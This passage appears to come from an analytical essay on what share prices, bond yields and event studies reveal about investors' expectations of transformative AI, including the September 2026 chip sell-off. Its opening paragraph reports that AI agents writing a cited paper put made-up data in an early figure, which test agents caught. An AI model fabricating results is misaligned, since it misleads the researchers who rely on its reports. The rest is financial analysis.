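AI agents wrote the paper, and Chen reports several errors in their work. Early drafts had made-up data in the opening figure, which the test agents caught. The final version treats consumption after extinction as zero when it should be undefined. Chen also says that a proposition about when households would block AI development is wrong as written, because his specification should have excluded extinction risk there. The figures in the table follow from the model's equations, but the simplified formula in the text is much less reliable. It gives a ratio of 76 instead of 26.5 for AI shares when the chance of a singularity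 is 1%.

The S&P 500 trades at about 94 times its dividends, according to Wachter and Wachter, far above any ratio in Chen's table. So even if the calculations are correct, the model doesn't match actual share prices. It might explain why AI shares cost more than others, but not why shares in general are so expensive.

Wachter and Wachter also reach the opposite conclusion about risk. In their model, AI booms make investors richer, which means AI shares pay out when they need the money least. Investors therefore demand a higher return for holding them. The two papers disagree about whether a typical shareholder will be richer or poorer after AI arrives. Nobody knows which is right, and the answer may depend on tax policy as much as on technology.

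Past returns can't settle this yet. People accept low average returns on insurance, so if Chen is right, AI shares should earn less on average than other shares. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, find the opposite. They measured each firm's exposure by how closely its share price follows growth in the use of AI models through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 400 models. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the most exposed fifth of firms outperformed the least exposed fifth by about 0.6% a week, or about 37% a year compounded. That seems far too much to be an ordinary reward for risk. Borri and colleagues acknowledge that investors may have been revising their views of which firms AI will help or harm. A run of good surprises of this kind can produce high returns even on an asset that people bought as insurance.

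### Which firms a delay would hurt

The firm in the first example resembles an AI developer. Other firms earn their money at different times, so the same delay affects them differently.

| Type of firm | How AI affects its income | Effect of a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Customers pay to use its models | Revenue comes later, but computing commitments remain |
| Chip maker | Sells hardware before transformative AI arrives | Small if customers keep building, severe if they cancel or can't pay |
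| Cloud company | Rents out computing power | Chips age before enough customers arrive |
| Software firm that AI may displace | AI may replace its products | Two more years of profit |

The value of AI developers depends most directly on what advanced AI will earn, and building it first may not be enough to secure those earnings. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) notes that valuing firms that make or apply models requires accounting for the cost of running the models, competition, customers who leave, and how long a firm can keep its prices up. Five customers provided a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to NDTV, so losing even one could hurt the company.

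Chip makers get paid during the build-up, so they could profit even if transformative AI came much later than their customers hoped. Anthropic, for example, has a $161 billion agreement over five years involving Broadcom, and expects to spend more than $20 billion on AMD systems. But if AI developers' revenue disappoints, they may cancel orders or fail to pay, which would hurt chip makers even if they had made no bet on the arrival date.

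Cloud companies own equipment that loses value while they wait for AI to arrive. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses a quarter of its value each year, so 56% of its value remains after a two-year delay. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $381 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and are forecast to spend $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter calculate how much AI productivity must rise for each company's spending from 2024 to 2027 to break even, using their own estimates of 2027 spending.

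| Company | Rise in AI productivity needed to justify its spending |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 2.0 times |
| Meta | 2.5 times |
| Alphabet | 3.1 times |
| Microsoft | 3.6 times |
| Oracle | 6.1 times |

Oracle needs the largest rise because its investment started small and has grown the most. These figures count all capital expenditure in 2022 as AI spending, including Amazon's warehouses, so the rises needed are probably larger, especially for Amazon. The table also doesn't show how well each company could survive a disappointment. Amazon and Alphabet have large profits from other businesses, which would help them through a delay that could bankrupt a firm with only AI revenue.

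A delay in AI progress raises the value of a software firm that AI may displace. Suppose the firm earns 100 a year until AI replaces its product, and nothing afterwards. At a 10% discount rate, it is worth 249 if that happens in three years and 379 if it happens in five. The same two-year delay that lowers the developer's value by 31% raises this firm's value by 52%.

Real companies are harder to classify. Microsoft sells software that AI might replace, but it also rents out the computing power that AI needs. The results of Borri and colleagues suggest that exposure extends well beyond technology, since retail has the most positive exposure, and health and non-durable goods have the most negative. But OpenRouter handles only about 2% of global AI use, and developers probably make up an unusually large share of its users. A firm that gains from more use of today's models might still lose from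 transformative AI.

### Why share prices are a poor gauge of timelines

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, call it "simply futile" to use the price of AI shares to work out when investors expect transformative AI. They give four reasons, of which they consider the most important to be that AI companies can earn high profits only if AI is aligned. A low share price could therefore mean that investors expect AI late, or that they expect it soon and think it will be fatal.

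Investors might also expect aligned AI soon without expecting shareholders to benefit. A government could nationalise the company that builds it, or the company could cap its investors' profits, as OpenAI had promised to do when Chow and colleagues wrote their paper.

Their third reason is that even if investors expected OpenAI to build transformative AI within a year, no share index would show this directly, because OpenAI was not listed. Anthropic's listing would partly fix this, though its share price would also reflect its chances against its rivals.

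Even the direction of the effect is unclear. A share that pays profits D every year is worth D / r, where r is the discount rate. If D is 5 and r is 5%, the share is worth 100. If transformative AI doubles the profits but faster growth raises the discount rate to 12%, it is worth only 83. Chow and colleagues therefore prefer to look at interest rates instead.

One reader replied that comparing AI shares with other shares would avoid the last problem, since a higher interest rate affects both. That helps, but even an investor who knew that Chen's model was exactly right couldn't tell from these prices whether the market expected a safer singularity or a more likely one. In the model, AI shares cost 1.7 times as much as others both when a singularity has a 0.8% yearly chance and carries no risk of extinction, and when it has a 1% yearly chance and carries a 20% risk. The price-dividend ratios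 themselves are also nearly the same in both cases.

Another reader pointed out that nobody knows what AI shares would be worth if investors expected no AGI at all. Nvidia was then worth about $400 billion, and nobody could tell from its price alone how much of that came from hopes for AI. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* similarly notes that when a share looks too expensive, the market may be wrong, or the analyst's model may have left out future growth or misjudged the risk.

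Changes in valuation are also ambiguous. *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (Advisor Perspectives, 2025) describes models by the finance scholars Pástor and Veronesi in which the price of AI-linked shares relative to earnings falls as AI's economic importance becomes clearer. Such a fall could look like a loss of faith in AI, even if nobody had changed their timeline.

Wachter and Wachter nevertheless derive a probability from share prices. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500 were 1.06% of its price, and inflation-protected government bonds yielded 2.7%. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require another 5% for the risk of holding shares, for a total return of about 8%. Dividends must then grow by about 7% a year to justify the price. If all of that growth comes from AI booms, each of which multiplies AI productivity by about 2.7, the chance of a boom is roughly 4% a year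 after 2030.

The estimated chance of a boom depends heavily on the assumptions. If investors require a risk premium of only 3%, the chance falls below 3% a year. If 2 percentage points of the dividend growth would have happened without AI as well, it falls to about 1.6%. Even an accurate estimate would not give an arrival date for transformative AI, because a boom in this model is a jump in one sector's productivity, and the economy could have several booms before AI transforms it.

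## What interest rates reveal about investors' timelines

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that interest rates are a better gauge of timelines than share prices, because the prospect of either a good or a fatal outcome should raise them. People have little reason to save today if they expect to be very rich in ten years, and even less if they expect to be dead. In both cases they lend less and borrow more, which pushes up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Long-term real rates were low in January 2023, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or financial markets were badly wrong.

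### The saving rule

A household that saves one more dollar gives up what the dollar would buy now. Next year it has 1 + r dollars to spend, if its members are still alive. It keeps saving until the two are worth the same:

u′(C₀) = (1 − δ)(1 + r) u′(C₁) / (1 + ρ)

Here u′(C) is the value of an extra dollar to someone who consumes C, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and ρ is impatience, the extent to which people prefer enjoyment now to the same enjoyment a year later. Economists usually assume that u′(C) = C^(−γ), where γ is risk aversion, the quantity that Growiec and Prettner call θ. If consumption grows by g a year, the rule becomes, for small numbers,

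r ≈ ρ + δ + γg

With impatience of 1%, a γ of 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is about 3%. If aligned AI raises growth to 30% a year, the threshold Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, the rate rises to about 31%. If growth stays at 2% but humanity faces a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate is about 8%. In the data Chow and colleagues collected, real rates never went above 5%.

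Historical data give some support to the growth part of the rule. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be faster when yields on inflation-protected bonds were higher. These observations overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than the same number of independent observations would. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of the argument, adds professional forecasts from 89 countries and finds the same relationship, contrary to some other recent work.

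### What a 30-year bond should yield

A long-term bond's yield is roughly the average of the short-term rates that investors expect over the life of the bond. Suppose short-term real rates are 2% until transformative AI arrives and 10% afterwards. If investors are sure it will arrive in year 10, a 30-year bond's real yield will be about 7.3%, the average of ten years at 2% and twenty at 10%. If they are sure it will arrive in year 20, the yield will be about 4.7%.

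Uncertainty about when AI will arrive weakens the signal from interest rates, because investors average the bond's possible values rather than its possible yields. The table shows what $100 due in 30 years is worth today, with continuous compounding.

| Belief about arrival | Value today | Yearly yield |
|---|---|---|
| Certain in year 10 | $11 | 7.3% |
| Certain in year 20 | $25 | 4.7% |
| 50% chance in year 10, otherwise not within 30 years | $33 | 3.7% |
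| 25% chance in year 10, otherwise not within 30 years | $44 | 2.7% |
| Not within 30 years | $55 | 2.0% |

If transformative AI were certain to arrive in year 10, the bond's yield would rise by 5.3 percentage points. A 50% chance adds only 1.7 points, because most of the bond's value then comes from the futures without transformative AI, in which investors discount the $100 much less.

For May 2026, Wachter and Wachter used a yield of 2.7% on inflation-protected government bonds. If this is treated as a 30-year yield and the ordinary rate is 2%, it implies a 25% chance of arrival in year 10. The same yield implies a 37% chance if the ordinary rate is 1.5%, and only about 7% if it is 2.5%. Nobody knows the ordinary rate that precisely. The American 30-year real yield rose from below zero in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of that year, and most of that period was before the release of ChatGPT.

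Yields are more informative about extreme forecasts. A chance *p* of extinction before a bond matures in T years adds −ln(1 − p) / T to its yearly yield. If all investors shared Hubinger's view that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, ten-year yields would be about one percentage point higher, a difference that other changes could easily hide. Christiano estimates a takeover risk near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps. If a takeover made savings worthless, that risk would add about 23 percentage points to a three-year yield. Governments borrow at far lower rates, so investors either reject his estimate, expect companies to act, or don't adjust their saving to such risks.

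### Why savers might not respond

Suppose a fund manager is convinced that transformative AI will arrive in 2032, while everyone else ignores the possibility. She can bet on higher interest rates by shorting long-term bonds. Like a bet against AI shares, this pays off only if other people become convinced early enough for her to enjoy the money, because once the AI arrives she would be either dead or too rich to need it.

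An investor who expects transformative AI soon could save less and spend more on herself, but one person's spending can't noticeably reduce the world's savings. Something like tens of millions of savers would have to change their plans to move long-term interest rates. On this view, those rates reflect the expectations of the world's better-off households, few of whom have thought much about AI timelines.

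Chow and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that somebody with short timelines can borrow at a low fixed rate and spend the money before advanced AI arrives, which benefits them even if nobody else is ever convinced. They also describe asset prices as roughly a wealth-weighted average of investors' views, so a rich minority can have a disproportionate effect. They estimate that if markets were wrong, investors could easily make $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone.

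But lenders limit how much people can borrow without collateral, and someone who expects to survive and keep their property may prefer to buy AI shares. Low rates are therefore fairly good evidence that most wealthy savers don't expect transformative AI soon, but much weaker evidence of what the best-informed investors expect.

People who think the future is less likely have a reason to spend more today, because money spent now brings enjoyment whatever happens later. Some critics also doubt that people save less when they expect to die, since it can make sense to plan only for the futures in which planning helps, but some evidence suggests that they do. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are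 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These people could still leave savings to their families. Expecting extinction removes that motive too, so it should reduce saving even more. However, Chow and colleagues found essentially no direct evidence on extinction risk and interest rates.

The most serious objection to the rule is that uncertainty raises saving. If growth is uncertain, the rule gains another term:

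r ≈ ρ + δ + γg − ½γ² × (variance of growth)

With impatience of 1%, a γ of 2, growth of 2% and no uncertainty, the real rate is about 5%. If AI raises expected growth to 4%, but with a standard deviation of 20 points, faster growth adds 4 points to the rate and uncertainty subtracts 8, so the rate falls to about 1%. People save more because they might end up much poorer, even though on average they expect to be richer.

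For the same reason, disasters that people survive tend to lower interest rates, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge. Catastrophes other than extinction, such as a permanent loss of human control, could therefore raise or lower rates.

Faster growth might also not raise interest rates if AI keeps producing new things worth buying, or if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours. An extra dollar would then stay valuable however large the economy became. Neither possibility weakens the effect of extinction risk on rates.

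### Racing to be rich before AI arrives

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, describes a motive that could raise both saving and interest rates. In his model, AI replaces all human labour when it arrives, and the income that workers used to earn goes to whoever controls the AI. A household with capital k gets a share of this income proportional to (k / K)^λ, where K is the average household's capital. If λ = 0, every household gets the same share, and if λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital gets a 10% larger share.

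In the model, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year when transformative AI arrives. Without any prospect of transformative AI, the real interest rate would be about 2.8%. The table gives the rates in the first year after people start to expect transformative AI, using one timeline based on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and another based on Metaculus.

| Timeline | λ | One-year rate | 30-year rate |
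|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 0 | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra | 1 | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Cotra | 4 | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Metaculus | 0 | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus | 1 | 16.3% | 12.5% |
| Metaculus | 4 | 18.5% | 15.4% |

More saving would normally push interest rates down, but in this model only capital counts towards a household's share of AI income. Bonds don't count, so they have to pay much more to attract buyers. Because every household saves more, none gains an advantage over the others, and they all consume less while they wait for that income.

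With λ = 1, saving starts at about 80% of output, which Maresca calls extreme. The treatment of bonds is also a weakness, because a household could presumably sell its government bonds and buy AI shares shortly before arrival. If bonds counted towards the household's share too, they would no longer have to pay extra, and the interest rate would equal the return on capital. Because heavy saving reduces that return, the same race could then lower interest rates.

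The rows with λ = 0 correspond to Chow and colleagues' original argument without extinction risk. Even these give 30-year rates of 5.7% and 7.2%, well above the 2.7% yield of May 2026. Either investors as a group don't hold such timelines, or they don't save as the model assumes. In March 2026, in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet shown up in interest rates.

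### How bond yields move around AI releases

An event study compares price changes around dated news with price changes at other times. It can show whether AI news moves interest rates even if no one knows what rates would be without AI.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds around major AI releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The dates fall between November 2022 and December 2025, and 16 of them are in 2025.

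Yields fell around the releases, whereas the basic saving rule predicts that they would rise if the releases made investors expect transformative AI sooner. The average decline was more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks after a release. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outsiders often get early access. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

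Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by how the median date on Metaculus' AGI question changed between 15 trading days before each release and 15 trading days after. The date moved earlier around 17 releases, which they treat as good news for AI progress, and later around 13, which they treat as bad news.

Many other events moved bond yields in these years, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how easily chance could produce the same pattern. In the first test, they picked 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. In the second, they kept the real release dates but shifted the bond data by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The second test allows for laboratories timing their releases in response to one another, but it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025 because it needs many months of later bond data. Both tests use a regression to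 separate the effects of releases that came close together.

The table gives p-values, corrected for the number of bonds tested. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if AI releases had no effect on yields. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Test and window | All 30 releases | Good news (17) | Bad news (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
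| Random dates, 15 trading days either side | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Random dates, 30 trading days either side | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.744 |
| Shifted data, 15 trading days either side | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Shifted data, 30 trading days either side | 0.150 | 0.120 | 1.000 |

Yields fell around good news and did not rise around bad news. The evidence for the fall is fairly strong over the shorter window but weaker over the longer one, which is the study's baseline. Some loss of precision is normal with a longer window because it includes more unrelated news.

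A third test checked whether larger movements in Metaculus forecasts were associated with larger movements in yields. They were over the shorter window, with a correlation of 0.61 for ten-year inflation-protected bonds and a corrected p-value of 0.003 across all bonds. The relationship was weak over the longer window, with a p-value of 0.44.

The fall around good news survives several other checks. It remains when Andrews and Farboodi leave out any single date, including GPT-4's release, which came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out two or three dates never reverses it, though some combinations make it statistically insignificant. It stays significant for longer maturities when they control for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

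Oddly, bad news did not have the opposite effect. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases were still good news, only less so. Metaculus also asks whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, and that probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the "bad" releases and 1.3 around the good ones. But it had passed 95% by the autumn of 2023 and could hardly rise further, so almost all of the difference comes from the earliest releases and explains little about the later ones.

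The first version of the study, on releases in 2023 and 2024, also found falling yields. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered the question in its title with "No", because a simple economic model links lower yields to lower expected growth or a lower chance of catastrophe. The July 2026 version concludes that investors seem to take transformative AI seriously, because AI releases move the prices of bonds with no direct connection to AI. These conclusions are compatible because investors can think AI is important enough to change bond prices without expecting it to make the economy grow faster.

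### What lower yields would mean under the saving rule

To infer investors' beliefs from the falls, Andrews and Farboodi used inflation-protected bonds to calculate the interest rates investors expect more than ten years ahead. On average, a release lowered these rates by about 0.098 percentage points. In the saving rule, a fall of that size can come from a 0.098-point drop in the yearly chance of extinction. With a γ of 2, it can also come from a 0.049-point drop in expected annual growth, because the rule multiplies growth by γ.

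The first reading covers more than extinction, because Andrews and Farboodi consider any extreme outcome after which savings no longer matter, including a world so rich that everyone can have whatever they want. They can also use their model to look for changes in uncertainty about growth, which would affect distant rates more than near ones. They found almost no sign of such a change.

A lower chance of an extreme outcome can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary government bonds with maturities of nine years or more became more expensive relative to inflation-protected ones around the releases. Extinction would make both kinds of bond equally worthless, so a change in its probability should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. Investors may also have expected lower inflation in the long run.

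Multiplying the estimates by 30 releases gives very large totals of 1.47 points less growth a year, or 2.93 points off the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. These totals are probably too high because they count the same days repeatedly. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the whole period had only about 800. The second total also implies that investors put the yearly chance of an extreme outcome at nearly 3% in late 2022. The long-term real rate was then only about 1.6%, so the combined contribution of impatience and ordinary growth would have to be negative.

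Even the estimates for a single release are hard to accept, because it is unclear why a better AI model would make investors expect slower growth. Andrews and Farboodi call their own model's assumptions implausible and consider several alternatives.

### Other explanations for falling yields

AI may enrich some people at the expense of others, which could lower interest rates even as growth rises. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a later model by Maresca in which expected growth can rise from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that the people who determine the price of safe bonds may own few shares and depend on their wages. If they expect AI to reduce those wages, they save more, even though the economy as a whole is growing faster. They resemble the household in Chen's model that loses income to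 AI, except that they buy government bonds instead of AI shares.

If this is right, the low yields that Chow and colleagues took as evidence for long timelines could also be consistent with short ones. The effect on rates depends heavily on the assumptions. In one of Maresca's two models, expectations of transformative AI raise interest rates above 10%, and in the other they lower rates almost to zero.

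Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They doubted that 30% growth could happen without benefits across the whole economy. Even if AI enriched only a small elite, they argued, that elite would want to spend some of its expected gains before AI arrived, and its wealth would give it a large influence on interest rates. The economist Ricardo Caballero assumes instead that rich households save a larger share of their wealth, so AI gains increase the supply of savings and push rates down.

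In both explanations, people who own AI assets gain first. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price mostly moved no more around the releases than around random dates, which is some evidence against both explanations. This evidence isn't decisive, because much of the gain may have gone to the owners of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whose shares the public could not buy.

*U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026) argues that good news about AI makes government debt safer. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than spending does, which leaves more money to pay bondholders. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth is 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government loses $572 billion in revenue, while mandatory spending falls by only $43 billion.

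They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of government debt now worth about $32 trillion and lower yields by about 70 basis points (101 in another passage of the same article). In the earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days. A rise in expected growth of only about 0.01 points a year would explain that. A small fall in yields could therefore reflect slightly more optimism, whereas under the saving rule it implies pessimism.

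Several other prices fit poorly with the explanation that government debt became safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron attribute about two fifths of the effect to lower expected inflation, but yields on inflation-protected bonds also fell, which lower expected inflation should not cause. The cost of insuring against a US government default hardly changed around the releases. Corporate bond yields also fell around good news. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should have widened, but Andrews and Farboodi found no sign of that. The explanation could still hold if AI also made companies safer, but that is an extra assumption.

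### Open and closed models

Nearly all the releases in these studies were closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. Its sample includes 47 models released from late 2022 to 2025, 23 of them open.

The yield on 30-year government bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points around releases of closed AI models and rose by 11 to 15 around releases of open ones. These effects roughly cancel out, so a long series of releases may have changed interest rates very little overall, which would resolve much of the puzzle of the implausibly large totals. The rise around open models is less certain, with p-values between 0.04 and 0.08, compared with 0.01 or less for the fall around closed models.

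Metaculus forecasts of AGI shifted similarly around open and closed model releases, so changes in timelines can't easily explain why yields moved in opposite directions. The difference is easier to explain if yields also depend on who gains from AI. Profits from a closed model go mainly to one company and its investors, who may save most of them. An open model lets many companies build their own products, and they may borrow to do so, which would push rates up. Björkegren mentions this kind of investment as a possibility but doesn't test it.

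He also finds no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, a distinction Andrews and Farboodi rely on. Their sample is almost entirely closed models, and including open ones could hide the difference. Björkegren finds hints that yields fall further after closed releases that move the date earlier, but he describes these estimates as extremely imprecise.

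Björkegren also split the releases in other ways, such as by model capability and by whether the open models came from China, but none of these splits explained yields consistently. With so few releases, a researcher who tries enough categories will eventually find one that seems to matter by chance. Releases since the end of 2025 are a better test of the open-closed and Metaculus splits, because the researchers chose these categories before seeing how yields would respond.

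## How share prices have reacted to news of faster or slower progress

The shares of chip makers and software firms depend on AI much more directly than bond yields, which depend on the whole economy. Share prices should therefore react more clearly to news about the pace of AI. Nvidia's shares fell 3.4% on 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei called for slower development, though some of that fall might have happened anyway, for other reasons.

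### Separating the news from everything else

An event study estimates how a share would have moved without the news and subtracts that from how it did move. *The Price of Permission* (2026), which applies the method to a 2023 change in the shares eligible for certain stock indices, uses a standard version called the market model:

r = α + βm + ε

Here r is the share's return on a given day and m is the market's. β is how far the share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, α is its usual return when the market is flat, and ε is the part of the return that the market doesn't explain. The paper estimates α and β from returns between 250 and 30 trading days before the event, which keeps last-minute rumours out of the estimate. The abnormal return on the day of the news is r − α − βm.

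Suppose, for illustration, that α is zero, Nvidia usually moves twice as far as the market, and its unexplained daily moves have a standard deviation of 2%. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.48% on 14 September, so the model predicts a fall of about 1% for Nvidia and leaves an abnormal return of −2.4%. An unexplained fall at least that large would happen about one day in nine. The adjustment also removes too much of Nvidia's fall, because Nvidia is one of the largest companies in the index and helped to pull it down.

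The measured reaction also depends on which trading day is matched to the news. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) assigns company reports that appear after the market closes to the next trading day. Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, so Monday's prices also reflected all other news since Friday's close. The length of the window affects the result too, so *Aspect-Level Obfuscated Sentiment in Thai Financial Disclosures* (2025) repeats its event study with windows of one, three and five days on either side of the event.

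Even a careful estimate for a single day is weak evidence. Investors may have expected the news, so that the price moved earlier and the study underestimates the effect. They may also have overreacted, and the study then overestimates the effect because the price soon reverses.

### The sell-off of 14 September 2026

Within two days of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, had publicly agreed with him. AI shares fell worldwide on the Monday.

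| Share or index | Closing move, 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| SoftBank (Tokyo) | −10.7% |
| Intel | About −6% |
| Philadelphia chip index | −5.9% |
| AMD | More than −4% |
| Nvidia | −3.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −0.6% |
| Adobe | +5.3% |
| Intuit | +5.5% |
| Autodesk | +7.8% |

Most of these figures come from Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026) and The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026). The Intel figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* and is probably also a closing figure, since the article's price for Nvidia matches Nvidia's closing fall. Many headlines that day used larger intraday falls. For example, SoftBank was down more than 14% at one point, according to Mint's *SoftBank share price tumbles 14%*.

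Despite the losses, more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. The chip index was still up 57% for the year, compared with about 67% the Friday before.

The software firms that rose had fallen in earlier sessions because investors feared competition from AI companies. Slower AI progress would give these firms more time, though some of the rise may also have been a rebound. Cybersecurity shares gained too, which Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure* attributes to the warnings about AI-driven attacks.

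Shares in some of the companies that spend most on AI also rose. In morning trading, Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that communication services, the sector that contains Alphabet and Meta, had gained 2.79% by the close. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slows, the big cloud companies can stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already have. He compared this to Amazon, whose cash flow surged when it cut back on building warehouses after the pandemic.

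Luria's argument is compatible with the earlier point that delay hurts cloud companies because their chips age while the companies wait for customers. A cloud company loses if customers arrive late for capacity it has already bought, but gains if a slower race lets it buy less. The rise in Alphabet's and Meta's share prices suggests that investors cared more about the prospect of buying less on this occasion. Dan Ives, another analyst, thought that Meta and other developers could use the delay to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

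Many investors doubted that a slowdown would happen. Luria noted that no laboratory had announced a pause in training, and an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Los Angeles Times that there would be no "material slowdown". Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) quotes Deutsche Bank as saying it was hard to imagine firms slowing down while their rivals pushed ahead.

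Nvidia's 3.4% fall is hard to interpret because a share price reflects both how likely investors think an event is and how much they expect it to cost the company. The fall could mean that investors saw a 10-percentage-point increase in the chance of a slowdown that would cost Nvidia a third of its value, or a 50-point increase in the chance of one that would cost it only 7%.

### Other news that day

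Saudi Arabia had shut down an important oil pipeline after an attack. Brent crude approached $110 a barrel in the morning and closed up 1% at $105.68. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time since 2023, which made shares less attractive. Traders also saw about a 90% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise its interest rate that Wednesday, though share prices already mostly reflected the expected rise. Bank of America's shares fell 5.1%, more than Nvidia's, because the bank's chief executive expected lower investment banking fees.

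Oil prices and bond yields may explain part of the overall market's fall, but they can't easily explain why chip makers fell while software firms rose. Higher yields reduce the value of distant profits in both industries. The gap between the two groups is therefore better evidence of a reaction to AI news than the fall in either the Nasdaq or Nvidia alone.

SoftBank had a different problem because Altman had told Fortune, in an interview published on Saturday, that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026. He said a listing would be ill-advised with so much happening on safety. SoftBank's total investment in OpenAI was expected to approach $65 billion by October, and a listing would have made that stake easier to value and sell. SoftBank had also arranged a $10 billion loan linked to its OpenAI shares.

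SoftBank had already fallen 12.5% on 26 June 2026, after reports that OpenAI might delay its listing until 2027, according to The Business Times' *Nikkei ends 4% lower as SoftBank tanks on OpenAI IPO delay report* (2026). IANS's *SoftBank stock plunges 13 pc on reports of possible OpenAI IPO delay* (2026) gives volatile technology shares, not safety, as the reason for the possible delay. The June fall was larger than the September one, and nobody had called for slower AI development that week, so the delayed listing could account for SoftBank's whole fall in September. But investors had known since June that a delay was possible, so its confirmation should have moved the price less.

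### The following weeks

The Nasdaq soon recovered from the September fall, then lost far more for other reasons.

| Date in 2026 | Nasdaq Composite | Change since 11 September |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September | 26,333 | |
| 14 September | 26,186 | −0.6% |
| 19 October | 26,431 | +0.4% |
| 2 November | 25,164 | −4.4% |
| 20 November | 22,618 | −14.1% |
| 23 November | 24,090 | −8.5% |

Asianet Newsable's *Nasdaq 100 Sees Best Day In Nearly A Month* reports that the Nasdaq fell 4.5% in the week to 16 October, ending a four-week rally. Counting back four weeks puts the start of that rally in the week of the September sell-off.

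In October investors worried about who would pay for the build-out. The Philadelphia chip index fell about 15.7% over eight days, its longest run of falls since October 2008, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq climbs as chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back*. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, lost more than a quarter of its value in a week because of concern about its $50 billion of debt. Investors also worried about Anthropic's revenue, which rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $16.8 billion in the third. Growth at that rate would multiply revenue by about 4.4 in a year, a little below the five to seven times that forecasters expected but well above the illustrative threshold for slow progress given earlier. The revenue figure was mild evidence for later AI timelines, but it came at the same time as much worse news about debt.

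Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on 29 October, their worst day on record. The company had spent more cash than it took in and reported disappointing growth in its search business, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More drops for AI and tech stocks overshadow gains* (2026).

In November a scandal at Nvidia affected AI share prices more than anything else did. The company's shares fell nearly 23% in one week, while its board investigated whether a foreign spy had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. They rose 31.5% on 23 November, when he unexpectedly returned to the job, as the Los Angeles Times' *Stocks surge and recover half of last week’s plunge* (2026) reports. CoreWeave rose 22.3% the same day. Nvidia's one-day rise was about nine times as large as its fall on 14 September. Several commentators also shortened their timelines sharply in November, but AI share prices were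 a poor guide to timelines that month because they mainly reflected the news about Huang.

The September reaction can't be measured over two months because the market recovered within a few weeks, and nobody can tell whether investors stopped believing in a slowdown or whether unrelated good news outweighed the prospect of one.

### Cheaper progress

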